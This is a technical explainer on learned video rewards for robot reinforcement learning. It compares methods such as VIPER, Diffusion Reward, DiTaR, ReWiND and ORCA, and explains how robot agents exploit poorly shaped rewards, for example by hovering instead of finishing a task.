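The reward nevertheless helped on tasks that the videos didn't contain. On five such tasks from Meta-World, agents with the entropy term did much better than agents with only RND and the success signal. The model had probably learned what purposeful arm movements look like in general, since its training videos didn't show how to complete these tasks. That would discourage many of the odd motions that a novelty bonus also rewards. The success signal then identified which purposeful movements completed the task.

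### Removing one term at a time

Huang and colleagues ran most of their ablations on Door and Hammer, two Adroit tasks, with three runs per setting. Exploration is hard in these tasks because each action has up to 28 numbers, compared with four for a Meta-World arm.

Removing the sparse task reward sharply reduced performance, though less so in Door. The paper's explanation is that novelty and success partly coincide in Door, because an open door is both new to the agent and the goal. In Hammer, the hand has to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, and an agent can find many new situations without getting near the nail.

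Performance was best with the weight α at about 0.95 and dropped significantly at either extreme. With α close to 1, the agent has almost nothing but novelty to guide it through a very large space of possible movements. With α close to 0, it gets almost no novelty bonus, and Huang and colleagues suggest it can get stuck in a local optimum, such as hovering.

On the third Adroit task, Pen, they set α to 0. The hand has to turn a pen to a given angle without letting go, and a strong novelty bonus can lead it to drop the pen, even though the same bonus took the place of the success signal on Door. For a new task, a designer has to know, or find out by experiment, whether the bonus will help or hurt.

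### How large must the success signal be?

Huang and colleagues found that agents also did poorly when β was too low. The hovering example shows why the size matters. With the expert's mean subtracted from the likelihood reward and γ = 0.99, hovering for ever is worth about 22. A successful grasp earns −1.98 and ends the episode. If the agent also receives a single payment S for success, grasping is the better choice only if

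S − 1.98 > 22,

so S has to exceed about 24. With a payment of 1, the agent would go on hovering.

If the episode instead continues and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from the grasp onwards, these rewards are worth up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, which is easily enough to make grasping the better option. A time limit reduces the value of both options, but grasping is still better whenever at least three steps are left. Without these rewards, at least 22 steps must be left for grasping to be better.

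Diffusion Reward gives the learned term a small weight, so the task reward can outweigh it more easily. If we divide the example's rewards by their standard deviation and multiply them by 0.05, hovering forever is worth only about 1.7, and a one-time reward for finishing has to exceed about 1.8. A one-time reward of 1 is still too small, but a reward of 1 per step is over 50 times what the agent needs.

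VIPER's raw reward is much harder to balance against the sparse task reward. In the earlier illustration with 64 codes per frame, the reward for a well-predicted frame was about 37 higher than for a poorly predicted one, which is enough to outweigh a success reward of 1.

The right size for the success reward therefore depends on the rest of the reward. In *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply the success signal by 10, and by 100 on an assembly task. Their learned reward, which compares the agent with a generated video, can give up to 250 for matching a single frame.

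A large task reward also makes it worthwhile for an agent to attempt the task while it still fails often. With the raw likelihood reward alone, trying to grasp was better than hovering only if at least about 45% of attempts succeeded. Adding a reward of 1 at every step after success lowers that threshold to about 6%. However, the task reward can't influence an agent that has never received it, so the novelty bonus and the learned term have to lead the agent to its first success.

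### Opposite results in 2023 and 2026

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues gave every agent the success signal and varied the rest of the reward. The success signal alone was enough for easy tasks such as Reach and Dial Turn. Adding RND helped with moderately difficult tasks, such as pushing a coffee mug into place, but results on Door and Hammer were still unsatisfactory. Diffusion Reward did best overall, beating the best competing method by 38% on Meta-World and 35% on Adroit, averaged over five runs.

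Even with the success signal added, VIPER's reward did surprisingly badly, falling short of RND without any likelihood term. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the varying size of the log-likelihoods, which can cancel the effect of the novelty bonus. But the standardised version of VIPER's reward also did worse than Diffusion Reward.

They also trained agents on Door and Hammer with all four combinations of video model and reward. Replacing VIPER's transformer with a diffusion model helped, and so did replacing log-likelihood with entropy.

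In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported nearly the reverse. All of their agents received the success signal and the RND bonus and differed only in the learned term. The table gives the final success rate and the number of tasks on which it was at least 80%.

| Learned term | Meta-World, success | Meta-World, tasks at 80% | ManiSkill, success | ManiSkill, tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
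| None | 56.8% | 6 of 12 | 74.6% | 2 of 4 |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 4 of 12 | 40.9% | 1 of 4 |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 1 of 12 | 30.8% | 0 of 4 |

Both learned terms made the agents perform worse and learn more slowly, and Diffusion Reward, the winner in 2023, came last. Agents without a learned term took an average of 68% of the Meta-World training budget to reach 80% success, compared with 73% for agents with VIPER and 92% for agents with Diffusion Reward. These averages count tasks on which agents never reached 80% success as taking 100% of the budget.

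The two studies largely agree on VIPER and disagree mainly on Diffusion Reward. In both, agents rewarded for novelty and success did better without VIPER's likelihood term than with it. Li and colleagues normalised VIPER's reward, so an unsuitable scale can't fully explain this result.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

Li and colleagues took their training program from Diffusion Reward's released code and kept the same learning algorithm, discount factor and RND network, which rules out many of the usual differences between laboratories.

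They used the same weights for all learned rewards on a given task, which might have favoured their own method, DiTaR. But on ten of the 12 Meta-World tasks, the weights were Huang and colleagues' defaults, 0.05 for the learned reward and 0.95 for RND, so an unsuitable weighting can hardly explain a success rate of 13.1% there. The weighting could have mattered more on ManiSkill, where the learned reward had a weight of 0.95 on one task and 0.5 on another.

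Li and colleagues also retrained the competing reward models themselves, which may account for part of the gap. Researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, and a badly trained video model would hurt the agents that rely on it but not those with no learned term. The same caution applies to VIPER's poor results in 2023, since Huang and colleagues had retrained it.

The two studies used mostly different tasks, with only Coffee Push and Dial Turn in both sets of Meta-World tasks, and Li and colleagues used a newer version of the benchmark. Huang and colleagues saw the clearest benefit on Door and Hammer, where novelty and the success signal had achieved little. A learned term had less room to improve results on Li and colleagues' tasks.

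A less obvious difference is how long the agent holds each action. It repeated every action for three simulator steps in Huang and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, but chose a new one at every step in Li and colleagues' experiments. This could make a learned reward worse in several ways.

Without repetition, neighbouring frames are more alike, the condition under which VIPER's arms on RLBench barely moved. A pause also takes up three times as many frames, so the average pause in the hovering example would grow from ten frames to 30, about where the raw likelihood reward starts to favour hovering for ever at γ = 0.99. A success 120 simulator steps away would keep only 30% of its value after discounting, compared with 67% with repetition, when it is 40 decisions away.

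Diffusion Reward may suffer most from this because it uses only two past frames, while VIPER normally uses a longer window. With repetition, the two frames show several simulator steps of movement, but without it they may be almost identical, which makes it hard to tell a slow approach from a standstill. None of these papers changes the repetition on its own, so this explanation is a guess, though it would be easy to test.

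### How other researchers' tests turned out

In *TeViR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Diffusion Reward with their own method. They trained agents on eight Meta-World tasks for 1 million steps, with three runs each, and repeated every action three times, as Huang and colleagues had. Adding Diffusion Reward to the success signal enabled agents to open a door and a drawer, which agents with only the success signal struggled to do. Results also varied less from run to run.

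That favours Diffusion Reward, but the agents with only the success signal had no RND bonus, which is a standard part of Diffusion Reward. The improvement could have come from that bonus, which rewards novelty, rather than from the video model. Li and colleagues' comparison is better in this respect, because their agents without a learned term kept the bonus.

Chen and colleagues then removed the success signal and doubled the training time. Agents trained with VIPER's reward or with what remained of Diffusion Reward failed most of the eight tasks. On the door-closing task, the Diffusion Reward agent learned the right behaviour and then lost it. This task is easy, because the arm only has to slap the door shut, and agents made good progress on it with the success signal alone. The lapse suggests that the success signal helps an agent reach the goal and also keeps it there when the learned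 reward would let it drift away.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness on 12 Meta-World tasks without a success signal. VIPER and Diffusion Reward did well at closing a drawer but fell clearly behind Liu and colleagues' own method on nearly all the other tasks. The agents had only 500,000 steps, a quarter of what Chen and colleagues had allowed, so some might have caught up with more training.

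*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most uneven results. It compares agents that had only the task's own reward with agents trained with Diffusion Reward. In the table, results for Reach and Door are given as success rates in per cent, and those for Walker and Hopper as returns.

| Task | Type of task reward | Task reward only | Diffusion Reward |
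|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World Reach | 0 or 1 | 25 | 60 |
| Adroit Door | dense | 60 | 0 |
| Walker Walk | dense | 640 | 28 |
| Hopper Stand | dense | 646 | 776 |

Diffusion Reward more than doubled the success rate on Reach, the only one of the four tasks with a sparse reward. Of the three tasks with a dense reward, it helped on one and severely hurt performance on the other two. A dense reward already guides the agent at every step, so a second source of guidance adds less and can conflict with the first.

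The walker's return of 28 means it failed almost completely. The entropy term may have rewarded lying on the floor, since a body lying there is easy to predict, though the table doesn't include enough to confirm this. Wang and colleagues report that on another task with a dense reward, moving an object from one bin to another, the arm grasped the object correctly and then carried it away from the target.

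Their result for Door also conflicts with that of Huang and colleagues, whose agents did well on the task with the same type of learned reward and a sparse success signal. Again, the later result comes from researchers promoting a competing method.

Diffusion Reward did better than VIPER in two tests on real robots. In both, the policy learned from a fixed set of recordings and never practised, so the reward didn't have to guide exploration. Huang and colleagues found a clear advantage for Diffusion Reward in pressing a button. Li and colleagues used 150 demonstrations of three tabletop tasks, and their policies succeeded in 26.7% of trials with Diffusion Reward and 16.7% with VIPER. With ten trials per task, that is eight successes against five, which is too small a difference to show which reward is better. Neither test shows how a policy would have done without a learned reward.

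Other kinds of learned video reward can clearly work beside a success signal. In Li and colleagues' study, DiTaR raised the success rate well above that of agents without a learned term, using the same weights. *MVR* (2026) removed Meta-World's dense rewards and combined the success signal with a reward from a vision-language model. On average, its agents did about as well as those trained on the dense rewards alone. They succeeded at hammering 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the dense-reward agents, but never pushed an object back to its target, which the dense-reward agents did 60% of the time. The comparison doesn't include agents trained on only the success signal, so it can't show how much the vision-language reward contributed.

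The evidence for VIPER's likelihood term is mostly negative once the agent has both a success signal and a novelty bonus. The entropy term has helped on sparse-reward tasks that are hard to explore, but it has done harm where the agent was already making progress. Before using either term, an engineer should train an agent on success and novelty alone, because otherwise a good result may have nothing to do with the expert videos.

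### What a success detector costs

These methods were appealing because a designer could film a task and let the agent learn from the video. Adding a success signal reduces that advantage, because someone has to build a detector for every new task. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to both VIPER and Diffusion Reward, although VIPER was designed to work without a task reward. The objection is fair for Diffusion Reward, given how much its performance dropped without the success signal.

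The usual reply is that success is much easier to recognise than progress. Liu and colleagues point out that people can easily judge whether an attempt succeeded and that reward models can easily learn to do the same. Measuring progress requires a number for every moment, and sometimes no number makes sense. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a spilled liquid and an object pushed out of the robot's reach. Neither corresponds to any stage of a successful attempt, so it's unclear how much progress either represents.

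Even experts can get a progress formula wrong. Liu and colleagues describe Meta-World's hand-written reward for opening a drawer, which gives the arm more reward for bringing its gripper close to the handle. The gripper can end up pressing against the outside of the handle, where it is very close but can't pull. A simple check of whether the drawer is open wouldn't reward that position.

Labelling success takes much less effort than labelling progress at every step. Li and colleagues trained each Meta-World agent for 3 million steps in episodes of 250 steps, or 12,000 episodes. Labelling success would take 12,000 yes-or-no judgements, one per episode, while labelling progress would take 3 million numbers. Even 12,000 judgements are too many for a person to make for each task, so outside a simulator the success detector usually has to be automatic.

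Chen and colleagues' method can run without a success signal, but the agents then failed to reach a 100% success rate on several simulated tasks. They attribute this to agents learning behaviour that only approximates the generated expert videos. For their two real-robot tasks, they trained an image classifier to recognise completion and used its output as the sparse reward.

With the success signal alone, the robot reached success rates of 65% and 90%, and adding the learned reward raised both to 100%. People stepped in to help the robot during training, equally often with and without the learned reward. Such help leads the robot to early successes it would otherwise have to find by itself, which probably explains why the success signal did so well on its own.

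A classifier can also mistake failure for success, and the agent will then be rewarded without finishing the task. Suppose the classifier in the hovering example mistakes a hand just above the object for a hand holding it. Hovering and holding then both receive an extra 1 per step, so the agent again chooses between them on the learned reward alone. Expert videos provide some of the images a classifier needs, since their last frames usually show success and their early frames don't. They contain few near-misses, so those have to come from the agent's own failed attempts, and someone has to label them.

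How hard it is to detect success depends on the task. It is easy to check with a camera or a scale whether a bowl has left the table, but harder to check whether someone would call a shirt neatly folded. Where the check is easy, a sparse task reward seems worth adding even though it means no longer learning from video alone, because it rules out hovering as a lasting solution. Li and colleagues also use sparse rewards in DiTaR, and they list this reliance as a limitation.

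## Can likelihood be made to reward progress instead of presence?

A likelihood reward encourages hovering because the agent receives the same good score again at every step. A difference reward is based on the change in a score between two moments, so the agent receives no reward when the score stays the same.

Suppose we score the arm's situation with a number φ between 0 and 1. The arm starts at φ = 0.2, moves above the bowl, hovers for two steps, drifts away and comes back.

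| Step | What the arm does | Score afterwards | Reward if the score is paid | Reward if the change is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves above the bowl | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2 | Hovers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Hovers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Drifts away | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 5 | Comes back | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | +0.3 |

In the last column's sum, every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to φ₅ − φ₀ = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Another 1,000 steps of hovering would add 500 to the total of the scores and nothing to the total of the changes. A loop that ends where it began also adds nothing to the total of the changes.

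The cancellation works only if the agent loses as much for going back as it gains for going forward. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, the bicycle earns 2 for a move forward and loses 1 for a move back, so it can gain a point per round trip forever without arriving. If it also loses an extra 3 points for each move back, it loses 2 per round trip, as it did originally. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards its goal but no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

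### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can safely add to a task. They give each state a number Φ, its potential, and add

F = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the task reward at every step. This is a difference reward in which the new score is discounted by one step.

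The proof that it is safe is another telescoping sum. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from before. After T steps, the shaping rewards add up to

γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to 0 and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

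Klassen derives the same result for single actions. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ of that state, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Because this holds under any policy, nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the task reward other than this kind of shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy look best.

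Without a task reward, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), whether the arm lifts the bowl, hovers over it or knocks it to the floor. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, the arm loses 0.005 per step while hovering, and if it hovers for ever, these losses exactly cancel the reward it earned for getting there. So shaping can help an agent reach a goal sooner, but a separate task reward has to define the goal.

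Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates of the actions' values include the potential. According to Klassen, the ideal potential of a state would be the highest return the agent can still collect from it, because learning would then be easy.

Robot researchers now apply the theorem to learned rewards. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn of a "semantic trap", in which a dense reward makes an agent value the intermediate steps more than the finished task. They avoid it with shaping that preserves the best policy. After they adapted their progress model to a new task with one demonstration, a robot's success rate rose from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or an hour of practice.

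### Potential left over at the end

Most robot episodes end after a few hundred steps, which leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T). *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that the agent can influence its final state, so this term can change which policy is best. For example, an arm that is above the bowl when time runs out keeps the reward for getting there.

The usual remedy is to set the potential to 0 at the last step, which takes back all the shaping reward the agent has received. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes two methods that do much the same for novelty bonuses, subtracting all the accumulated bonus at the end of the episode.

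*Tev* (2026), which builds long tasks for AI agents, deliberately keeps the leftover to give partial credit for unfinished attempts. At a weight of 0.25, the reward can favour the less successful of two policies only if their success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points and the less successful policy's failures end close to completion. But *Tev*'s potential measures exact progress towards a known end state, which a score based on likelihood does not.

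### How DiTaR computes its score

DiTaR applies differencing to a reward closely related to likelihood. Li and colleagues first compress the video into a description that should contain little besides what matters for the task.

They start with an existing video compressor, which turns a five-frame clip into two blocks of numbers, one for the start of the clip and one for what follows. They then train an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct the second block from the first. The decoder also receives the written instruction, such as "press the button". The encoder's output can hold only a little information, and the instruction already identifies the task, so training pushes the encoder to record everything else, such as the background.

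Next, Li and colleagues freeze both networks and remove the instruction from the decoder. They train a second encoder to supply the missing information, using only the video and the first encoder's output. The second encoder's output, just 128 numbers per clip, is the task-relevant latent z.

Another network, a rectified-flow model, learns how this latent normally develops. Like a diffusion model, it learns to remove noise. Training mixes z with random noise ε,

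z_τ = (1 − τ) z + τ ε,

and the model has to recover z from the mixture, the five frames before the clip and the instruction. The residual e is its average squared error. From this, DiTaR computes a score and a reward:

φₜ = exp(−eₜ)

rₜ = φₜ − φₜ₋₄

A perfect recovery gives a score of 1, and a large error gives a score near 0. If the residual falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over four steps, the score rises from 0.61 to 0.82, and the agent receives the increase, 0.21, as its reward. The program uses the same random noise for both scores so that a lucky draw doesn't look like an improvement.

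Like a probability, the score is high when the newest frames match what the model predicts from the earlier ones, though it isn't actually a probability.

### What differencing and the latent space contribute

To test the effect of differencing, Li and colleagues trained agents on φ itself and left everything else unchanged. They report learning curves but no final numbers. Differencing clearly helped on Coffee Pull and Faucet Open in Meta-World and on Push Cube in ManiSkill. On Dial Turn, which Huang and colleagues' agents had solved with the success signal alone, agents did about equally well with and without differencing.

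The test shows that rewarding the change in the score helps an agent more than rewarding the score itself. But all of these agents also received the success signal, so we can't conclude that either reward could teach a task alone.

The latent space also had a large effect. Li and colleagues replaced it with the output of an ordinary encoder, trained in one stage to reconstruct video without the instruction. They retrained the flow model on this output and kept the difference reward. Average success on the 12 Meta-World tasks was 67.2%, compared with 94.3% for the full method. Agents finished training with at least 80% success on seven tasks, down from 11, and success fell most on Coffee Pull, Drawer Open and Handle Pull.

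Applying differencing to an ordinary video encoding added about ten points to the 56.8% achieved without any learned reward. Most of DiTaR's advantage appeared only with the task-relevant latent.

The flow model also needs earlier frames as input. When Li and colleagues removed all five, agents made little progress on Handle Pull, learned more slowly on Window Close and Dial Turn, and ended with lower success on Coffee Push.

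### Where the shaping theorem doesn't cover DiTaR

DiTaR's reward has no γ, although its agents discount with γ = 0.99. The effect is easiest to see for a difference over one step, which splits into two parts:

φ(next) − φ(now) = [γ φ(next) − φ(now)] + (1 − γ) φ(next)

The part in brackets is exact potential-based shaping, so it can't change which policy is best in a task that never ends. The other part rewards the score itself, scaled to 1%.

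If the agent has no other reward, that 1% gives it the same preferences as the full score would. With log-likelihood as the score, the hovering hand from the earlier example would still hover forever at any γ below about 0.954. Differencing is useful mainly because the agent also has a task reward, and 1% of the score interferes with that reward far less than the full score does.

Over DiTaR's four-step gap, the share is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. Li and colleagues' normalisation can enlarge this share again, because it divides the reward by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.04, the agent would in effect earn about the full score at every step, before weighting. Subtracting the mean probably matters less, because the changes in a video nearly cancel out, leaving a mean close to 0.

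The original theorem also requires the potential to be a function of the environment's state. DiTaR's score depends on ten frames of video, so the same arm position can have different scores depending on how the arm got there. This gap is the least serious, because *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that in episodic tasks a potential can depend on any variables, as long as it meets a condition at the end of the episode.

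These gaps probably did little harm in Li and colleagues' experiments, because the learned reward had a small weight on most tasks and the success signal defined the goal. They would matter much more in a version that learns from video alone.

### Why a high score doesn't mean the task is nearly done

Even with exact shaping, DiTaR's score would measure how well the last few frames fit the recordings. An arm that approaches the bowl like an expert might score 0.9 while it is still half a metre away, and 0.9 again when it lifts the bowl like an expert. The difference between the two scores is 0, although the arm has done the whole task in between.

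The agent earns reward when its behaviour becomes more like the recordings. If it flails at first and then begins a proper approach, its score rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and it gains 0.6. If it then stops above the bowl when the model predicts further movement, the score might fall to 0.7, and the agent loses 0.2. After ten frames without movement, the clip and its history both show a motionless arm, so the score levels off and waiting no longer reduces the reward.

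This still gives the agent useful feedback. It learns within a few steps that a movement has taken it away from expert behaviour, long before the success signal could show that. Li and colleagues also compared DiTaR's reward at the same point in the episode across different stages of training, and it tended to rise on all 12 Meta-World tasks. A reward that tracks skill should rise in this way, but the evidence is weak because the agents were training to increase this reward.

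Differencing the score removes the reward for staying in a familiar stage. The agent gets more reward for moving to the next stage only if the score is higher there.

### Scoring frames by how late they come

The order of frames in an expert video provides such a score without any labels, because later frames are usually closer to completion. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict t/T from the instruction and the video up to frame t, where T is the length of the full video. If the instruction belongs to a different video, the model is trained to output 0.

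A model trained only on successful videos gets no examples of progress falling, so Zhang, Luo and colleagues rewind some of the videos. For example, they play a 100-frame video up to frame 60 and then run it backwards for 20 frames, while the progress target drops from 0.6 to 0.4. If the robot has just picked up a cup, the rewound part looks like the robot dropping the cup.

Rewinding made the model better at judging failures. The model scored two failed, two nearly successful and two successful attempts at each of 17 Meta-World tasks that it hadn't trained on. The correlation between its ranking and the correct one was 0.82, compared with 0.56 without rewinding and 0.47 for the best earlier method.

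ReWiND handles pauses less well because its reward is the predicted progress itself, not the change in progress. An arm that stops at 0.9 still receives 0.9 at every step. A large success bonus makes up for this. In Meta-World, success gave a bonus of 200 and ended the episode, which could last at most 128 steps, so waiting could never give as much reward as finishing. On a real robot, the bonus was 125 and the limit was 250 steps. Waiting there at 0.9 for 200 steps would give 180 without discounting, which is more than the bonus, but only about 78 with γ = 0.99.

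A model that counts frames would make pausing even more attractive, since its output would rise with time alone. To prevent this, Zhang, Luo and colleagues mark the position of the first frame only. When they marked every frame, the ranking correlation dropped to 0.71, probably because the model had learned to predict rising progress whatever the video showed.

Agents trained with ReWiND learned new tasks quickly. After 100,000 steps on eight unfamiliar Meta-World tasks, they succeeded 79% of the time, about twice as often as agents trained with the best competing reward. Agents trained with only the success bonus almost never succeeded. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%, with a person signalling each success.

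ReWiND did less well in Li and colleagues' tests. Its agents did better than agents with no learned reward on Meta-World, with 65.2% success, but about 20 points worse on ManiSkill, with 55.0%. Li and colleagues normalised ReWiND's reward and replaced its 200-point bonus with the benchmark's own sparse reward, so agents may have had more incentive to wait than in the original design. In their real-robot test, where policies learned from fixed recordings, ReWiND reached 43.3% and DiTaR 83.3%.

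### Predicting the time between two frames

TimeRewarder, by Liu and colleagues, predicts the change directly. Its model looks at two frames, u and v, from an expert video of T frames and learns to output

d = (v − u) / (T − 1),

which is positive if v comes later and negative if it comes earlier. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the predicted distance from the agent's current frame to its next one. A normal step forward in a 100-frame task earns about 0.01, a pause earns about 0, and a step back costs about as much as the step forward earned. A loop should therefore earn close to nothing, though nothing forces the predictions to cancel exactly.

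TimeRewarder never trains on failed attempts either. The reversed pairs take their place, and these pairs matter most on tasks where the robot often fumbles. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on forward pairs only, it scored failed grasps as partial success, and the robot's success rate dropped sharply on a basketball task and on one that involves pushing a kettle with a stick.

Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten Meta-World tasks, with 100 expert videos per task and eight runs each. Within 200,000 steps, agents succeeded almost every time on nine of the tasks. They also did better on nine tasks than agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense reward.

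These agents also received a success signal, scaled to ten times the largest learned reward seen in the first 100 attempts. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the agents completed parts of the tasks but never succeeded within the 200,000 steps. That fits the idea that a difference reward can't supply a goal, but the runs were short, and the agents might have sometimes succeeded with longer training.

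Tasks with back-and-forth movement cause a different problem. Suppose a hand reaches into a drawer, leaves something there and withdraws, and it looks the same in an image of the reach as in one of the withdrawal. If the first image is four steps from the end and the second is one step from it, the model learns the average, 2.5, for both. Withdrawing the hand can then look like a loss of progress even though the task requires it. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model several past frames to help it distinguish them.

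### Learning from real failures

Rewound and reversed videos contain only situations that the expert passed through. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) object in *Event2Reward* that such videos can't show the failures a learning robot produces, such as a cup that slipped out of the gripper and fell back onto the table. Time labels don't help with recordings of these failures, because the labels keep increasing while the robot stalls or loses progress.

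The fallen cup clearly represents less progress than the moment before the drop, though it is hard to say whether it represents 20% or 40%. Nie and colleagues train their model on such comparisons. After a drop, the score must be lower than both its earlier value and its value once the robot has recovered. During a stall, it must stay about the same. Successful videos without such events still provide ordinary time labels, which set the scale of the score.

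Event2Reward then follows the shaping theorem closely. It uses predicted progress as the potential, adds γ × next progress − current progress to the task reward, and sets the potential to 0 in terminal states. A robot that finishes from a predicted progress of 0.95 therefore gets a shaping term of −0.95 on its last step, along with the task reward.

Across 40 simulated tasks, average success was about 18 percentage points higher than with the sparse reward alone. The table shows average success on real robots after 30 minutes of training. Robometer, an earlier progress model, learns from time labels and judgements of whole attempts.

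| Tasks | Sparse reward only | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three precise insertions | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Three object-handling tasks | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

The method needs much more than expert video. Nie and colleagues started from about 100,000 recordings of real robots, including failures. A language model and human annotators independently marked where each attempt stalled, went backwards or recovered. On one set of 8,146 recordings, they disagreed about the main type of event in roughly one case in eight.

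## What changes when the reward names the end state or the order of the steps?

Some designs are simpler than Nie and colleagues' progress model. They keep the expert video but compare the agent with only the last frame, with all the frames in order, or with a model-generated video of the finished task. Other designs learn to recognise success directly.

### Matching only the last frame

In *See to Touch*, Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a four-fingered robot hand on six tasks, such as unstacking bowls and opening a mint tin, using one human demonstration per task. The policy receives camera images and touch readings, but the reward in their method, TAVI, depends only on the images.

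They compared images with optimal transport. Optimal transport treats two videos as unordered sets of frames and searches for the pairing that makes the paired frames look as alike as possible. Every frame carries the same weight, and a frame can split its weight among several partners. The reward for the robot's frame t is then

rₜ = −Σⱼ C(t, j) μ(t, j),

where C(t, j) is the difference between that frame and the expert's frame j, and μ(t, j) is the weight of the pair.

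The equal weights already discourage hovering. If half of the expert's frames show the object in the air, then half of the frames of a hand that never lifts it must be paired with those, and these poor matches lower the reward.

But the pairing ignores order. Suppose an expert opens a drawer halfway through the video, so half the frames show it closed and half show it open. A robot that opens the drawer a quarter of the way through the episode and shuts it three quarters of the way through produces the same mix of frames, so it earns a perfect reward even though the drawer ends up closed.

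Guzey and colleagues saw a related failure on the real hand. When they compared all the frames, a failed attempt and a successful one both scored −11. In the failed attempt, the hand's pose was much like the expert's, but the object was in a different place. Good matches in the middle of the video offset poor ones at the end.

They therefore matched only the last ten frames of each attempt with the expert's last frame. The table shows successes in ten trials.

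| Task | All frames | Last expert frame |
|---|---|---|
| Unstacking bowls | 4 | 9 |
| Inserting a peg | 5 | 8 |
| Flipping a sponge | 6 | 8 |
| Picking up pliers | 3 | 7 |
| Opening a mint tin | 0 | 7 |
| Turning an eraser | 0 | 5 |

Each task had only ten trials, but successes increased on all six tasks, and the total rose from 18 to 44 out of 60.

The hand began by replaying the motor commands from the demonstration, and reinforcement learning added corrections to a few joints that Guzey and colleagues had chosen for each task, so the hand didn't have to find the route from the last frame. Ordinary video doesn't include motor commands. An agent that learns from scratch and gets reward only in its last ten frames would have much the same exploration problem as with a sparse task reward.

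The comparison also has to measure the right thing. When Guzey and colleagues added touch readings to the reward, the hand could end up just pinching its fingers together, which activated the sensors without completing the task. Comparing images is sensitive to camera position. When the researchers moved the camera by 2 cm without recording a new demonstration, success at unstacking bowls fell from nine trials in ten to six, and with shifts of up to 10 cm it fell to two.

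### Requiring the steps in order

*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole expert video and treats each frame as a subgoal. It requires a reward to be higher for reaching the subgoals in the right order than in the wrong order, and to increase with the number of subgoals reached.

They then built small grid worlds in which existing methods break these rules. Optimal transport gives an agent the same reward for visiting the subgoals in reverse. Dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition, respects order but can pair any number of the agent's frames with a single expert frame. An agent can therefore dwell at the second subgoal until the last few frames and earn as much as one that completes the task, even though this reward involves no likelihood.

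TemporalOT is meant to fix optimal transport by pairing only frames from about the same point in the expert's and agent's videos. This works if the expert and the agent move at matching speeds. If the expert moves quickly through the later steps, a slow agent that never reaches them can earn more reward than a fast one that finishes the task.

Huey and colleagues' own reward, ORCA, starts with a number between 0 and 1 for how well the agent's frame t matches subgoal j:

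P(t, j) = exp(−λ × distance between the two frames)

From this, the program computes the coverage C(t, j), which estimates how well the agent has reached subgoals 1 to j in order by time t:

C(t, j) = max{C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) × P(t, j)}

The maximum preserves credit for subgoals the agent has already reached. The product limits the credit for a subgoal when the agent has skipped an earlier one. With N subgoals, the reward is

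rₜ = C(t, N−1) × P(t, N),

so the agent needs good coverage of everything before the end and has to match the last frame now. If it leaves the final state, the reward drops.

Suppose the bowl video has three frames: the hand above the bowl, the hand gripping it, and the bowl in the air. The agent has matched the first frame at 0.9.

| What the agent shows | Match with frame 2 | Match with frame 3 | Coverage of frames 1 and 2 | Reward |
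|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand above the bowl | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Hand gripping the bowl | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Bowl in the air | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Empty hand raised, no grip before | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The empty hand looks similar to the finished task, so a reward for matching only the last frame would give it 0.7, while ORCA gives it 0.19. Hovering still earns a little at every step, but the finished state earns 27 times as much. This makes finishing the better choice only if the episode continues after the lift. If the lift ended the episode, hovering forever at γ = 0.99 would be worth 2.7, while gripping and lifting would be worth less than 1.

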